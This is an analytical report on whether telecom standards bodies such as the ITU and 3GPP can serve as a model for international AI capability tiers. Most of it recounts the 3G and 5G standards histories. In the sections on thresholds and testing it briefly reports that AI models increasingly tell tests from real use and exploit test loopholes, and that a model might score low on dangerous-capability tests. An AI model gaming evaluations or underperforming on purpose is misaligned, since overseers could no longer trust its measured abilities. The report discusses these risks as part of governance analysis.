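# Telecom standards bodies as a model for international coordination on frontier AI capability tiers

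## What a mobile generation is, and what an AI capability tier is

Mobile phones from different makers work together and across borders because competing companies, and the governments behind them, agree in advance on how the equipment must behave. Since the 1980s they have renewed that agreement about every ten years, each time introducing a new *generation* of mobile technology, from 2G to 5G, with 6G still in preparation. From 3G onward, a generation has officially meant the family of technologies that meets one set of requirements from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

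Artificial intelligence has no agreed series of levels like the mobile generations. Developers, researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to sort the most powerful AI systems into *capability tiers*. The same duties would apply to every system in a tier, and a developer whose model reached a higher tier would have to test it more, guard it better or hold it back. The companies that build these systems are based in rival countries, and a tier that binds only some of them may achieve little. Rivals in telecoms have repeatedly agreed on technical levels, but it is unclear how much of their method would carry over to AI.

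### Why phones need a standard

A standard is a document that sets out what a product or process must do. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary, adds that the text must be reached by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Following a standard is usually voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it.

Phones depend on standards more than most products do. A handset from one company has to find a mast from another, prove which subscriber it belongs to, take its turn on a shared radio channel and keep the call alive as its owner moves between masts. The owner may be in a country whose operator has never dealt with the phone's maker. Each step works only if both ends follow the same detailed rules. Makers also have a commercial reason to follow them, because a maker that departs from the shared rules mostly hurts itself. *Standards for AI Governance*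 (Cihon, 2019) points out that a phone that can call many others is more useful than one that can reach only its own model.

In 1998, standards organisations from Asia, Europe and North America founded the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) to write common specifications for a 3G system that built on GSM, the leading 2G technology. They chose to agree on shared rules beforehand instead of letting regional standards compete in the market.

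### Who does what in telecoms

Several kinds of organisation now share the work. At the top is the ITU, where states set the performance that a generation must reach and allocate the radio spectrum it will use. In February 2026 an ITU expert group agreed by consensus on 20 draft performance requirements for 6G, which a parent group was to consider for approval at a meeting on 1 December, according to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026). The requirements are minimums. Engineers can choose how to meet them, and the ITU does not promise that a technology which meets them will perform as well in a real network. They cover only the radio link between phone and mast. IEEE ComSoc's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026) stresses that 3GPP is responsible for the core network, which routes calls and data behind the masts.

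3GPP writes the specifications in enough detail for a manufacturer to build from. Engineers from member companies draft them by bringing proposals to working groups, and the technical groups above them approve the results at quarterly meetings. 3GPP periodically freezes a dated set of specifications, which it calls a *release*. IEEE's *3GPP Standards* explains that a release gives manufacturers a fixed target to build and test against. One generation spans several releases, and the first phase of 5G came in Release 15.

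3GPP is influential, but it has no power to compel anyone. According to 3GPP's *Partners*, its documents have no legal standing until its seven member organisations republish them as their own standards. Two of the seven are Japanese, and the others come from the United States, China, Europe, India and South Korea. Industry associations can also join, as "market representation partners". They advise on market needs and share in some decisions about the partnership, such as whom to admit, but they cannot set standards.

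3GPP also passes ideas up to the ITU. It has completed its first study of what 6G radio should be used for and what it should be able to do, and Microwave Journal reports that 3GPP can now contribute the study to the ITU. The companies that will have to meet the 6G requirements therefore help shape them.

Separate certification schemes check whether a particular phone follows the specification, using *conformance tests*, which are prescribed tests with a pass or fail result. Only after this can a phone be turned away, either by regulators, who decide whether it may go on sale, or by network operators, who decide whether to connect it. In Europe, for example, the CE mark covers safety, health and environmental rules for products on sale in the European Economic Area. Cihon notes that national regulators impose the sanctions if a product with the mark breaks those rules.

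### Frontier AI and the lines people propose to draw

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can handle a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images and programming. A 5G phone will still be a 5G phone in ten years, but last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. The boundary of a capability tier therefore has to be defined by something fixed that others can measure. Most proposals use one of three things.

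The most direct is a *capability threshold*, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards or stop. Help with biological weapons is the usual example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that drew on experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes several companies that released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards. The companies had tested the models and could not rule out that they would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. That possibility was enough to justify the safeguards, without proof that the models would give such help. This rule is more cautious than a pass-or-fail phone test, but also looser, because what a company can rule out depends on how thoroughly it has tested.

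A threshold specifies an ability, and testers check whether a model has it using an *evaluation suite*, a fixed set of tasks and procedures for measuring what a model can do or how it behaves. A regulator could start a tier at a given score on such a suite. For example, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) from the evaluation organisation METR tested public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. But, in the words of the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Bengio and colleagues report that, in testing generally, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

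*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, usually written as a power of ten. Measuring it doesn't require testing the model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and outsiders can debate it without access to the model. But training compute is an imperfect proxy for ability. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Training compute doesn't account for gains from that extra computing power.

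A newer candidate is *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing developers by it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), summarises the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each developer would commit not to cross an agreed limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone, and another limit would then apply. Of all the recent proposals, this one most resembles a sequence of mobile generations, although a generation sets a minimum for equipment to reach and Pachocki's limits are ceilings. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on loss.

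### From phones to models

Under the telecom-style proposal this report examines, states would agree on where the tiers lie. A technical partnership that includes the AI companies would write the evaluation suites and revise them in dated releases. Independent testers would run the suites on each new model, and national authorities would decide what a developer in a given tier may do. Different people have argued for different parts of this proposal, and few of them began with telecom as their model.

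In a 2019 report for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, Cihon made an early general argument for international AI standards. Cihon argued that national rules alone risk a race to the bottom, in which countries compete for AI industry by regulating lightly. International standards bodies already exist and have experience bringing experts to consensus, which does not require unanimity. Their standards are voluntary in name, but trade agreements, government purchasing rules and national laws can spread them or make them binding. Cihon also expected standards to build trust, because a laboratory that publicly commits to a known standard gives its competitors some information about its practices without publishing its systems.

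The evidence for this came from other industries. By 2017 an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had spread to 171 countries, with more than 360,000 certifications, even though certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. That is good evidence that a voluntary standard can spread internationally and that firms will pay to meet it, but much weaker evidence that the standard prevents harm. Cihon concedes that the ISO standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. Cihon also did not base the argument on telecoms, concentrating instead on ISO and the engineers' association IEEE and setting the ITU aside because its scope had historically been narrower.

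Cihon uses elementary game theory to distinguish two kinds of standard. With a "network standard", each party does best by doing what the others do. Once most phones use one radio protocol, a maker gains nothing by leaving it, so an institution may have to broker the agreement but need not police it. An "enforced standard" deals with harm that falls on other people. A factory that ignores a pollution rule saves money whether or not its competitors obey. If every factory reasons this way, they all pollute, although all might prefer a world in which everyone complied. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Agreement alone does not hold, so somebody has to audit, certify or punish, or else give those who comply a benefit that others cannot get.

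A phone's radio protocol belongs to the first kind. A tier for dangerous AI abilities looks much more like the second, because a developer that skips an expensive safeguard saves time and money while much of the risk falls on strangers. The developer still has some reason to be careful, since it would suffer too if its model caused a disaster, and customers may prefer a careful supplier. Cihon also argued that a standard is harder to establish the further its subject is from ordinary market transactions, and that one for safety in basic AI research was unlikely to develop without concerted effort from the AI community. If this is right, the success of 3GPP is a poor guide to how an AI tier would fare once agreed, though it may still help show how to reach the agreement.

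The explicit comparison with 3GPP comes from *Achieving Global AI Governance*, a November 2024 essay by Galmar, an engineer who now teaches at National Central University in Taiwan. Galmar worked on 3G phones from 2003 to 2005, which involved reading 3GPP specifications. Galmar calls 3GPP a model example of a partnership that introduced and regulated a new technology worldwide, and asks why AI governance shouldn't follow its example if the aim is to deploy AI across the world in a similar way. Galmar also suggests that 3GPP's member organisations could take the lead on specific technical standards for AI, given how close the two industries are.

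The same essay also gives a reason for caution. Galmar recalls that during the spread of 2G and 3G, the public worried mainly about radiation from phones and masts, which safety standards dealt with, and nobody discussed social harm. As a young engineer, Galmar read documents about such things as keeping a video smooth while the phone switched networks, and did not consider that a smoother experience might feed addiction. Smartphone addiction is now a recognised problem, and Galmar sees it among students. Galmar thinks that governing AI on the 3GPP pattern, with little input from civil society, could cause further social problems, some of which AI scientists have already foreseen.

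This opinion piece relies partly on one person's memory and does not show that wider consultation would have caught the problem in 2003. Galmar blames governments and service providers as well as the phone industry. But the warning fits 3GPP's purpose. Its members meet to make equipment work together, and a phone can satisfy every specification and still be bad for its owner. Galmar's question also depends on deployment being the aim. People who want capability tiers usually want a way to delay or restrict some systems, and 3GPP's founders did not set it up for that.

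The political starting point also differs. 3GPP includes both Chinese and American standards organisations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposes that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He treats agreement with authoritarian governments as a separate step, to be attempted as far as possible while considering how hard compliance is to verify. He adds that the steps need not come strictly in that order.

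Part of the difficulty in judging such ideas is that the word "standard" covers too much. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) observes that people broadly agree on the importance of standards for frontier AI safety but often leave unclear what type they have in mind. A shared vocabulary, a test method and a ceiling on training could all go by the name. Three questions help to separate them, and they apply equally to a phone and to an AI model:

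- Who sets the level?
- Who tests against it?
- What follows from passing or failing?

Two capability tiers can have the same technical content and still differ greatly in who tests the model and who decides what to do about the result. A company might write a threshold for biological risk, test its own model and decide how to respond. A government might adopt the same threshold, send in its own testers and block the model's release.

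A phone maker wants its phone to pass testing so that it can sell the phone. An AI developer may prefer that its model score low on a test of dangerous abilities, because a model that scores high crosses a threshold, and the developer then takes on extra duties or has to wait. The tester therefore has to check whether the model could have done better, which phone laboratories don't usually need to do.

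## The third-generation dispute: how rival blocs settled on one family of standards

The companies developing 3G nearly failed to agree on a standard. Between 1997 and 2000, European and Japanese manufacturers backed one radio technology while an American company and its customers backed another, and each camp held patents that could block the other. The ITU wanted a single worldwide standard, but in November 1999 it approved five radio technologies under one name, IMT-2000. The industry did not begin to converge on one technology until 4G, almost a decade later.

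### The rival technologies

The ITU invited proposals in 1997 and closed the list in June 1998. Ten were for ground-based networks. *Harmonization of Global Third-Generation Mobile Systems* (Zeng, Annamalai and Bhargava, 2000) reports that eight of the ten used code-division multiple access (CDMA), in which many phones transmit at once on the same frequencies and the receiver tells them apart by their codes. The rivals therefore agreed on the basic technique but disagreed about which version to use.

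Europe's standards institute, ETSI, chose W-CDMA in January 1998. Its main sponsors were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Japan proposed a closely related system, backed by its operator NTT DoCoMo. As Hjelm explains in *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication*, W-CDMA was compatible with GSM but not with cdmaOne, a rival 2G system that the American company Qualcomm had pioneered. Qualcomm and its American customers supported cdma2000, an upgrade of cdmaOne. China proposed TD-SCDMA, in which phone and mast take turns on one frequency band instead of using a separate band for each direction. Siemens of Germany supported its development, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

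Each side's engineering preferences matched the networks it had already sold. Schiesel (1999), in *'Holy War' Over the Future of Wireless*, reported that Qualcomm wanted 3G to work with existing CDMA systems so that operators could keep their investments. Qualcomm could then keep selling 2G equipment with the promise of an upgrade. Ericsson had no CDMA networks to protect, and said it wanted the most advanced system possible. Operators had similar motives. RCR Wireless' *3G Standardization Process Moves On to ITU* reported that GSM operators in the United States opposed a merged standard because it would give their cdmaOne competitors an advantage. The GSM camp was also larger, with 240 carriers in its association and 35 in the CDMA counterpart, according to an executive at the operator AirTouch.

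### The chip rate

Much of the dispute was over the *chip rate*. A CDMA transmitter multiplies each symbol of data by a much faster sequence of pluses and minuses, called chips, and the chip rate is the number of chips it sends per second. At 3.84 million chips per second, for example, a stream of 60,000 symbols per second gets 64 chips per symbol. A receiver that knows the sequence can combine those 64 chips back into one symbol, while signals sent with other sequences largely cancel out. A higher chip rate protects the same data better against interference but uses more spectrum.

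Existing cdmaOne networks ran at 1.2288 million chips per second. The designers of cdma2000 tripled that rate to 3.6864 million so that old and new equipment could work together. W-CDMA ran at 4.096 million, which was 11% faster than cdma2000 and not a whole multiple of the old rate. A cdmaOne operator adopting it would have had to build a new network. GSM operators needed new radio equipment with either rate, and some saw no reason to make the change easier for their competitors.

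Ericsson and many GSM operators argued that the higher rate let a network carry more traffic, while cdma2000 supporters cited studies that found no such gain. In December 1998 Ericsson offered to lower the rate to 3.84 million. Gregson (1998) reports in *ITU Could Stop Work on CDMA* that the head of the CDMA Development Group, which represented cdmaOne companies, asked what had happened to the major performance advantage. Qualcomm knew of no analysis showing that 3.84 million had an advantage over 3.6864 million. Ericsson's spokesman replied that lowering the rate hurt performance and that the company would go no lower.

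The chip rate's history doesn't help Ericsson's case. ETSI's original choice used 3.84 million, and the rate rose to 4.096 million only when Ericsson joined forces with NTT DoCoMo. After the offer, the two sides were about 4% apart. A gap that small probably held up a world standard only because it also determined which operators could upgrade cheaply.

### Patents as payment and as weapon

A *standard-essential patent* is one that anyone implementing a standard must use. Its owner can collect a royalty on every phone that follows the standard. This helps draw competitors into a joint standard, because a company that shares its invention gives up exclusive use but can earn money from a much larger market. The risk for everyone else is that a patent owner could demand almost any price once operators have built their networks.

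Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise, before adoption, that they will license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The promise does not fix a price. The ITU's *Patent issues related to the radio transmission technologies for IMT-2000 radio interface* (1999), a circular to its members, lists three possible answers: waiving patent rights, agreeing to negotiate licences on reasonable terms outside the ITU, or refusing both. If any owner refused both, the ITU could not adopt the technology.

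Twenty companies claimed essential patents on Japan's W-CDMA proposal and 22 on Europe's. Only two companies in the whole process refused to license. In October 1998 Qualcomm (1998) told the ITU that it would license its patents for cdma2000 but not for W-CDMA. The only exception would be a single merged CDMA standard that worked equally well with American and GSM core networks. Where two technical options performed equally well, that standard would also have to use the one closer to existing technology, which in Qualcomm's view meant a rate of 3.6864 million chips per second. Ericsson refused to license its patents for cdma2000 unless other companies reciprocated.

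The two refusals covered every CDMA proposal except China's TD-SCDMA, seven of the eight. Hjelm reports that Qualcomm expected a merged standard to greatly increase its licensing revenue. CDMA royalties made up 4.1% of its sales in 1998, so the company was fighting more over future than current income.

### Two partnerships and a trade row

During the patent dispute, ETSI, two Japanese bodies, one from South Korea and one from the United States signed the agreement founding 3GPP in Copenhagen on 4 December 1998. RCR Wireless' *Five Agree on 3G; Two Still Don't* called South Korea's involvement unexpected because it was a stronghold of cdmaOne. ETSI had proposed the partnership but declined to open it to technologies outside the GSM line, according to Zeng and colleagues. American organisers responded with a second partnership, 3GPP2, which began work on cdma2000 in January 1999. The Japanese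 and South Korean bodies joined both partnerships, and China's did the same in May.

Choi (최), an engineer at LG Electronics, explains in the memoir *3GPPs 국제 표준화 에피소드* that South Korea and Japan were interested in both technologies and gained a strategic advantage from taking part in both camps. Choi also recalls that membership guaranteed little. At the first meeting of 3GPP's radio group, delegates worked only on merging the European and Japanese texts, and Korean proposals gained acceptance much later. When a Korean operator offered what Choi considered a better way for a phone to find its first mast, European companies blocked it. This account comes from one participant, who favored the losing proposal. Choi still thinks the partnership model gave South Korea a fairer chance than it would otherwise have had.

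Governments joined the dispute because European law seemed to favour one side. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 128/1999/EC* (1999) required member states to allow 3G services by the start of 2002, under ETSI's standards where these existed. Within days, four senior American officials, including Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, wrote to the European Commission to protest. RCR Wireless' *U.S. Delegation Pushes for 3G Convergence* quotes one of them, the US trade representative, who argued that the American market was open to Europe's standard and expected the same in return.

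Gregson (1999) reported in *EC Maintains Support of Pan-European W-CDMA Network* that the Commission maintained that each country had to license at least one network of the European type but could license others too. Some American wireless officials thought this freedom was of little use, since investors were unlikely to fund a network whose customers could not use their phones across Europe. The US government threatened more than once to complain to the World Trade Organization.

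### The deadline that passed

In early December 1998 the ITU warned that unless the companies resolved their patent claims by the end of the year, it might consider only proposals that used time-division multiple access (TDMA), an older technique in which phones share a frequency by taking turns. Doing so would have eliminated both leading candidates.

Neither company gave way, and the deadline passed. The ITU at first set the affected proposals aside. But Fabio Leite, an ITU official, told RCR Wireless that the ITU's main worry was keeping to the timetable, and that members could change how they applied the patent policy (*ITU Assessing IPR Stand-Off; CDG Offers New Compromise*). By 5 February the ITU (1999) was asking members whether a "pragmatic approach" would serve industry and consumers better.

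The next day, representatives of 34 companies and 14 countries met at a resort outside Kuala Lumpur. Schiesel reports that they failed to reach a consensus on the next generation. But according to RCR Wireless' *ITU Members Say OK to 3G Technical Work*, most members wanted engineers to carry on regardless of the patents. Qualcomm, one of the two companies whose refusals had triggered the rule, was in the minority that wanted the ITU to enforce it by stopping work. Qualcomm thought this would put the most pressure on the industry to settle.

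Enforcement would have badly hurt operators, even though they had not refused anyone a licence. NTT DoCoMo, for instance, hoped to launch third-generation service by 2001 because its network was running short of capacity. Fourteen operators had already written to the ITU to support its work and urge manufacturers to arrange licences as soon as possible.

### A settlement that kept both numbers

Later that month, Roland Mahler of Deutsche Telekom's mobile business proposed a compromise in Washington at the Transatlantic Business Dialogue, a forum for American and European executives. He suggested one CDMA standard with three modes: one like W-CDMA, one like cdma2000 and one for bands in which phone and mast take turns transmitting. Operators would choose among them. Gregson noted in *U.S., European Execs Agree on Harmonized 3G CDMA Frame Work* that the plan left the chip rate and the patents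 unresolved. In March, the ITU's radio experts agreed in Fortaleza, Brazil, on a similarly flexible standard that also accommodated TDMA. Hjelm describes this as the only option they could reach consensus on.

Ericsson and Qualcomm settled their dispute on 25 March 1999. As Qualcomm (1999) announced, the companies licensed their patents to each other, with each paying royalties on the CDMA phones it sold. They promised fair terms to the rest of the industry and agreed to support a single standard with three optional modes. Qualcomm did not get the merged radio technology it had demanded, but cdma2000 would now count as 3G and Qualcomm could earn royalties from W-CDMA as well. Ericsson got its licences and bought Qualcomm's land-based network equipment business, which sold to the cdmaOne operators whose wishes Ericsson had resisted. Both companies were under pressure from the ITU's timetable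 and from a patent suit that Ericsson had filed against Qualcomm in 1996, which was due to go to trial in Texas in April.

The operators settled the remaining technical questions through their own body, the Operators' Harmonization Group, chaired by Li Mofang of China Telecom. AirTouch's *OHG Agreement* (1999) presents the deal that 38 operators reached in Toronto in May, with support from 13 manufacturers. W-CDMA would run at 3.84 million chips per second and cdma2000 at 3.6864 million, the same rates each camp had held to in December.

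More substantively, the agreement called for each radio mode to eventually work with either type of core network, so an operator's choice of radio would no longer depend on its core network. Specification writers would add "hooks", or places to attach the missing functions, to their 1999 releases and write the functions in 2000. The operators' group, which was arguing for a global standard, forecast that one would save the industry 26% of its costs in 2005 and bring in 72 million extra subscribers by 2010. Beijer, a critic quoted in Ericsson's *A stroke of genius*, remembers the group as a "farce" that American allies of Qualcomm had invented and European operators joined in order to disrupt.

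The ITU's radio experts approved the specifications in Helsinki on 5 November 1999. The ITU (1999) listed five interfaces on the ground:

| ITU name | Technology | Background |
|---|---|---|
| IMT-DS | W-CDMA | Europe and Japan; works with GSM |
| IMT-MC | cdma2000 | Qualcomm and US firms; upgrade of cdmaOne |
| IMT-TC | Europe's time-division mode and TD-SCDMA | Europe and China |
| IMT-SC | UWC-136 | US operators that used TDMA |
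| IMT-FT | DECT | European cordless phones |

The ITU's secretary-general declared that the standard enabled full interoperability. In practice, this meant manufacturers could build phones with several radios, so the handset had to handle part of the incompatibility left by the dispute. The operators had also asked 3GPP and 3GPP2 to consider merging by December 2000. 3GPP2 (1999) accepted their technical recommendations but agreed only to investigate a merger, and the two bodies stayed separate.

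### What TD-SCDMA brought China

TD-SCDMA made China the first developing country to originate a telecom standard and negotiate it through the international process. Chinese officials and engineers also held important posts. The ITU's *Major progress in Beijing on standardization of IMT-2000* (1999) records that, besides Li Mofang's role, Cao Shumin chaired the ITU group drafting the detailed radio recommendations. China also had weight in these talks because China Telecom already ran the world's largest GSM network, with more than 30 million users.

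China's TD-SCDMA standard proved expensive to use. In 2009 the Chinese government licensed it to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and gave the company's two competitors W-CDMA and cdma2000. Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put China Mobile's total investment at about 200 billion yuan (some $32 billion), most of it for the network. By late 2011 the company had only 40% of China's 3G customers, according to *China Mobile Pays a Price for Being First*, and many of those customers used fixed-line handsets and bought no data. A Stanford scholar quoted by Knowledge at Wharton called the policy a mistake that officials would never admit. ITU approval had given TD-SCDMA the same official status as W-CDMA and cdma2000, but it could not bring customers or a supply of good phones.

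### Why 4G had one winner

For the next generation, 3GPP developed Long Term Evolution (LTE), while Qualcomm promoted Ultra Mobile Broadband (UMB) as the successor to cdma2000. The decisive customer was Verizon Wireless, which had built its American network on Qualcomm's technology but was 45% owned by Vodafone, a GSM operator. Verizon Wireless chose LTE in 2007. Urgent Communications noted in *Verizon Wireless chooses LTE for its 4G migration* that the choice would let it and Vodafone develop a common platform with global reach.

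LTE also had a technical advantage for such operators. UMB's selling point was that calls could pass smoothly to and from existing cdma2000 networks, but Fierce Network reported that 3GPP2's standards had added the same ability to LTE. LTE does not use CDMA, so the old chip rates no longer favoured either camp. RCR Wireless' *Qualcomm ditches UMB for LTE* reported that Qualcomm abandoned UMB in November 2008 after failing to win over even operators with recent cdma2000 upgrades. An analyst told RCR Wireless that the technology worked but had no support. The American operators Sprint and Clearwire were still planning to use another system, WiMAX, at the time.

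### Agreement, or one name for a disagreement?

The ITU arguably deserves credit for the outcome. It set the timetable and required patent owners to declare their intentions by a fixed date. Ericsson offered to lower its chip rate within days of the ITU's warning. After Fortaleza, the ITU asked operators what they needed, and they responded with the Toronto agreement. Qualcomm and Ericsson then formally promised the ITU that they would license every mode on fair terms.

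A less generous reading is that the ITU gave the competing standards one name and left the market to settle the dispute. Ericsson's own history comes close to this view. According to that history, the word "family" meant that the ITU did not have to decide on detailed specifications and nobody had to lose face.

For the radio technologies, the less generous reading fits better. The chip rates were never harmonized, neither company lost its place over the missed deadline, and 4G operators converged on LTE without an ITU ruling against UMB. But the market did not settle the matter alone. European law guaranteed a place for W-CDMA, the Chinese government chose each operator's technology, and a standards partnership, 3GPP, developed LTE.

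The ITU deserves more credit on patents. It could not compel anyone to license, but under its rule a dispute between two companies threatened to delay every operator, so the operators pressed for a settlement. The industry could accept a family of standards because a phone can carry more than one radio. A family of AI capability tiers with different limits would be harder to accept because developers could choose the loosest.

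## How 5G was defined, written and judged

5G never split into rival standards as 3G had. 3GPP wrote nearly all of the specifications, and companies argued mostly within it. The ITU still ran a procedure like those it had used for earlier generations. It published performance requirements, invited anyone to submit a candidate technology, and gathered outside evaluations before deciding. It sent out the invitation in March 2016 and scheduled completion for November 2020. This procedure is the closest thing telecoms has to an entrance test for a capability tier, although the ITU judges designs on paper and leaves phone testing to others.

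### Performance levels, with the design left open

5G's official name is IMT-2020. Report M.2410, the ITU's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (2017), contains 13 requirements, which the ITU approved that November. The telecoms blog 3G4G (2017) quotes their stated purpose, which was to set a level each candidate had to reach before the ITU would consider it for 5G.

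The requirements cover three kinds of use: mobile broadband, very large numbers of simple devices such as sensors, and critical links that must be both fast and dependable, such as those that control machinery. The main levels appear in the ITU's *The outcome of the evaluation, consensus building and decision* (2020):

| Requirement | Level | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Peak data rate | 20 Gbit/s to the phone, 10 Gbit/s from it | Broadband |
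| User experienced data rate | 100 Mbit/s to the phone, 50 Mbit/s from it | Broadband in a dense city |
| Latency (delay over the radio link) | 4 milliseconds; 1 millisecond | Broadband; critical links |
| Connection density | 1,000,000 devices per square kilometre | Sensors |
| Reliability | 99.999% of 32-byte packets arrive within 1 millisecond at the edge of coverage | Critical links |

The peak data rate is 200 times the user rate because it assumes that one phone has the whole radio channel to itself and that no errors occur. The user rate is the rate that at least 95% of users in a simulated city must reach.

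The user rate is the amount of spectrum the network has multiplied by how efficiently the technology uses it. The ITU required an efficiency of at least 0.225 bits per second for each hertz of spectrum for that near-bottom user. At that minimum, a network would need about 444 MHz of spectrum to reach 100 Mbit/s (100 million divided by 0.225). A network with a quarter of that spectrum would still be 5G, but would deliver roughly a quarter of the rate.

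One requirement, energy efficiency, had no numerical target. A candidate only had to be able to let equipment sleep often and for long periods.

The ITU's reliability requirement for 5G fixes the packet size, the deadline and the failure rate, but leaves engineers to choose the antennas, the signal format and the error-correction method. In the 3G dispute, the ITU had been caught between two companies arguing about a chip rate, but for 5G the equivalent arguments went to 3GPP.

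### How 3GPP turns a need into a specification

A company that wants a feature in a 3GPP release must first get it onto the work programme. The process usually begins with a *study item*, in which a working group examines the problem and compares solutions. A *work item* follows, in which the group writes the specification. Each item needs a short description listing its tasks and approval from one of the senior technical groups.

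3GPP rations meeting time because it is scarce. According to 3GPP's *Highlights* (2025), SA2, the working group responsible for the architecture of the core network, divides each meeting into 36 time units. This gave it 324 units for the nine meetings planned between March 2025 and September 2026. It set aside 156 units (just under half) for new studies and specifications, 91 for maintaining older releases and 77 as a buffer. The senior group can also shrink a proposal when approving it.

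Engineers write the specifications in three stages. Suppose that factories want to control robots over a mobile network. In stage 1, engineers describe the service needed from the user's point of view, such as how quickly a command must arrive. In stage 2, they work out the architecture, which sets out what each part of the network will do and which parts need to communicate. In stage 3, they define the protocols, down to the content of each message. ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), the European edition of 3GPP's rulebook for its documents, also lists a feasibility study, which often comes first, and test specifications, which often come last.

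An editor from a member company maintains the draft. When it is about 60% stable, the working group shows it to the senior group, and later submits it for approval. After approval, the technical content can change only through a *change request*, which any member may file. The form must give the reason for the change and the consequences of refusing it. Each request should cover a single topic so that the group can accept or reject it whole. Support staff keep every request in a database, including the rejected ones.

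*Freezing* a release narrows the permitted changes further. Members can no longer add features, modify existing ones or tidy the wording. They can still correct an instruction that would make the system malfunction, or an ambiguity that could lead two manufacturers to build incompatible equipment. A senior group may allow an exception by consensus. ETSI's reason for the strictness is that companies build the equipment almost in parallel with the writing, so a late change may affect chips already designed.

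An AI evaluation suite could borrow this system fairly directly. A frozen version would let testers compare models from different developers on identical tasks, and change requests would record who wanted a test altered and why. But while studying a frozen specification for two years helps a phone maker build a better phone, an AI developer given the same time with a frozen test may train a model that does well only on that test.

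### Consensus, and the 71% rule

3GPP's groups try to settle everything by consensus, often with an informal show of hands. If that fails, the chair can call a vote. Under 3GPP's *Third Generation Partnership Project Working Procedures* (2024), a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so a minority with just over 29% can block it.

Several rules limit a large company's voting power. A corporate group may have many subsidiaries that are each members, so 3GPP caps it at 16 votes in any ballot and at eight through any one regional partner. At least 30% of the eligible companies must take part in a vote held at a meeting. When a 3GPP group must choose between two options, the chair splits the choice into two yes-or-no questions and decides which to ask first. This gives the chair some influence, because the group reaches the second question only if the first one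 fails.

The coordination group above the technical groups uses the same threshold and gives each regional partner one vote. If all seven vote, five votes (71.4%) are just enough to pass a decision, so no partner, including the American or Chinese one, can block it alone or with one other.

3GPP has deliberately made voting inconvenient. Hayes, in *Procedures for the New Age*, recalls that members always used to vote in person and even a proxy had to be carried to the meeting by hand. Electronic votes are now possible, but the procedures still recommend voting face to face, to encourage members to reach consensus rather than vote. A member that disagrees with a chair's ruling on a vote can appeal to the coordination group.

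### Release 15 and the fight over codes

The hardest argument in Release 15, the first 5G release, was over error-correcting codes. Radio links corrupt some of the bits they carry, so the transmitter adds extra bits, calculated from the data, that the receiver uses to find and correct errors. A better code allows more data through the same channel, and its owner may hold standard-essential patents.

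Three families of code were in contention in 2016:

- Turbo codes had served 3G and 4G, and engineers knew them well.
- Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager developed at MIT around 1960, rely on many small checks, each involving only a few bits. A chip can run the checks in parallel, which suits very high data rates.
- Polar codes were the newest. Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University in Turkey published them in 2009. They combine uses of a noisy channel so that some positions become almost perfect and others almost useless, and then put the data in the good positions. Arıkan proved that with long enough blocks they reach the theoretical maximum for a wide class of channels.

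Qualcomm and Samsung were among the companies that supported LDPC codes. Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes and led the campaign for them. Others preferred to improve the turbo codes they already had.

3GPP's radio group met in Lisbon in October 2016 and chose LDPC codes for large blocks of broadband data, but could not agree on small ones. At its next meeting, in Reno in November, it chose LDPC for the small blocks too, and polar codes for the control information that tells a phone when and how to transmit. Technical arguments supported this division, since LDPC decoders are fast and polar codes do well on short messages. The division also gave the main backers of both codes a place in the standard.

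The two codes, unlike the two chip rates of 3G, do different jobs in a single system, and every phone contains both. The companies still split the gains, but customers did not end up with incompatible networks.

### Early delivery

In March 2017, 3GPP agreed to bring part of Release 15 forward to December, about six months ahead of the main specifications. Operators were impatient, and Verizon in the United States and KT in South Korea had already prepared their own 5G specifications. Further delay could have led to competing 5G standards, which 3GPP exists to prevent.

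Engineers could finish "non-standalone" 5G early because it used the existing 4G core network, so the radio specialists did not have to wait for their colleagues to finish the new core. In this version, a phone uses the new 5G radio for speed but relies on 4G for its basic connection. 3GPP approved the non-standalone specifications in Lisbon in December 2017 and the standalone ones in June 2018, and corrections to both continued long afterwards.

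The ITU's requirements governed the work only loosely. 3GPP chose its codes a year before the ITU approved the requirements, and finished approving its first 5G radio specifications a month after that approval. Companies already knew roughly what was coming because the ITU had published a general vision of 5G in 2015. Operators in South Korea and the United States launched commercial services in April 2019, more than a year before the ITU ruled that the technology qualified.

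Judging 5G after its launch did little harm, because an early phone that fell short would only have been slow. An AI tier meant to hold back dangerous systems would require judging them before launch, and nothing in the 5G timetable shows that the ITU's procedure could do that.

### Three ways to check a claim

The ITU's *Guidelines for evaluation of radio interface technologies for IMT-2020* (Report M.2412) specifies whether each requirement is judged by simulation, analysis or inspection.

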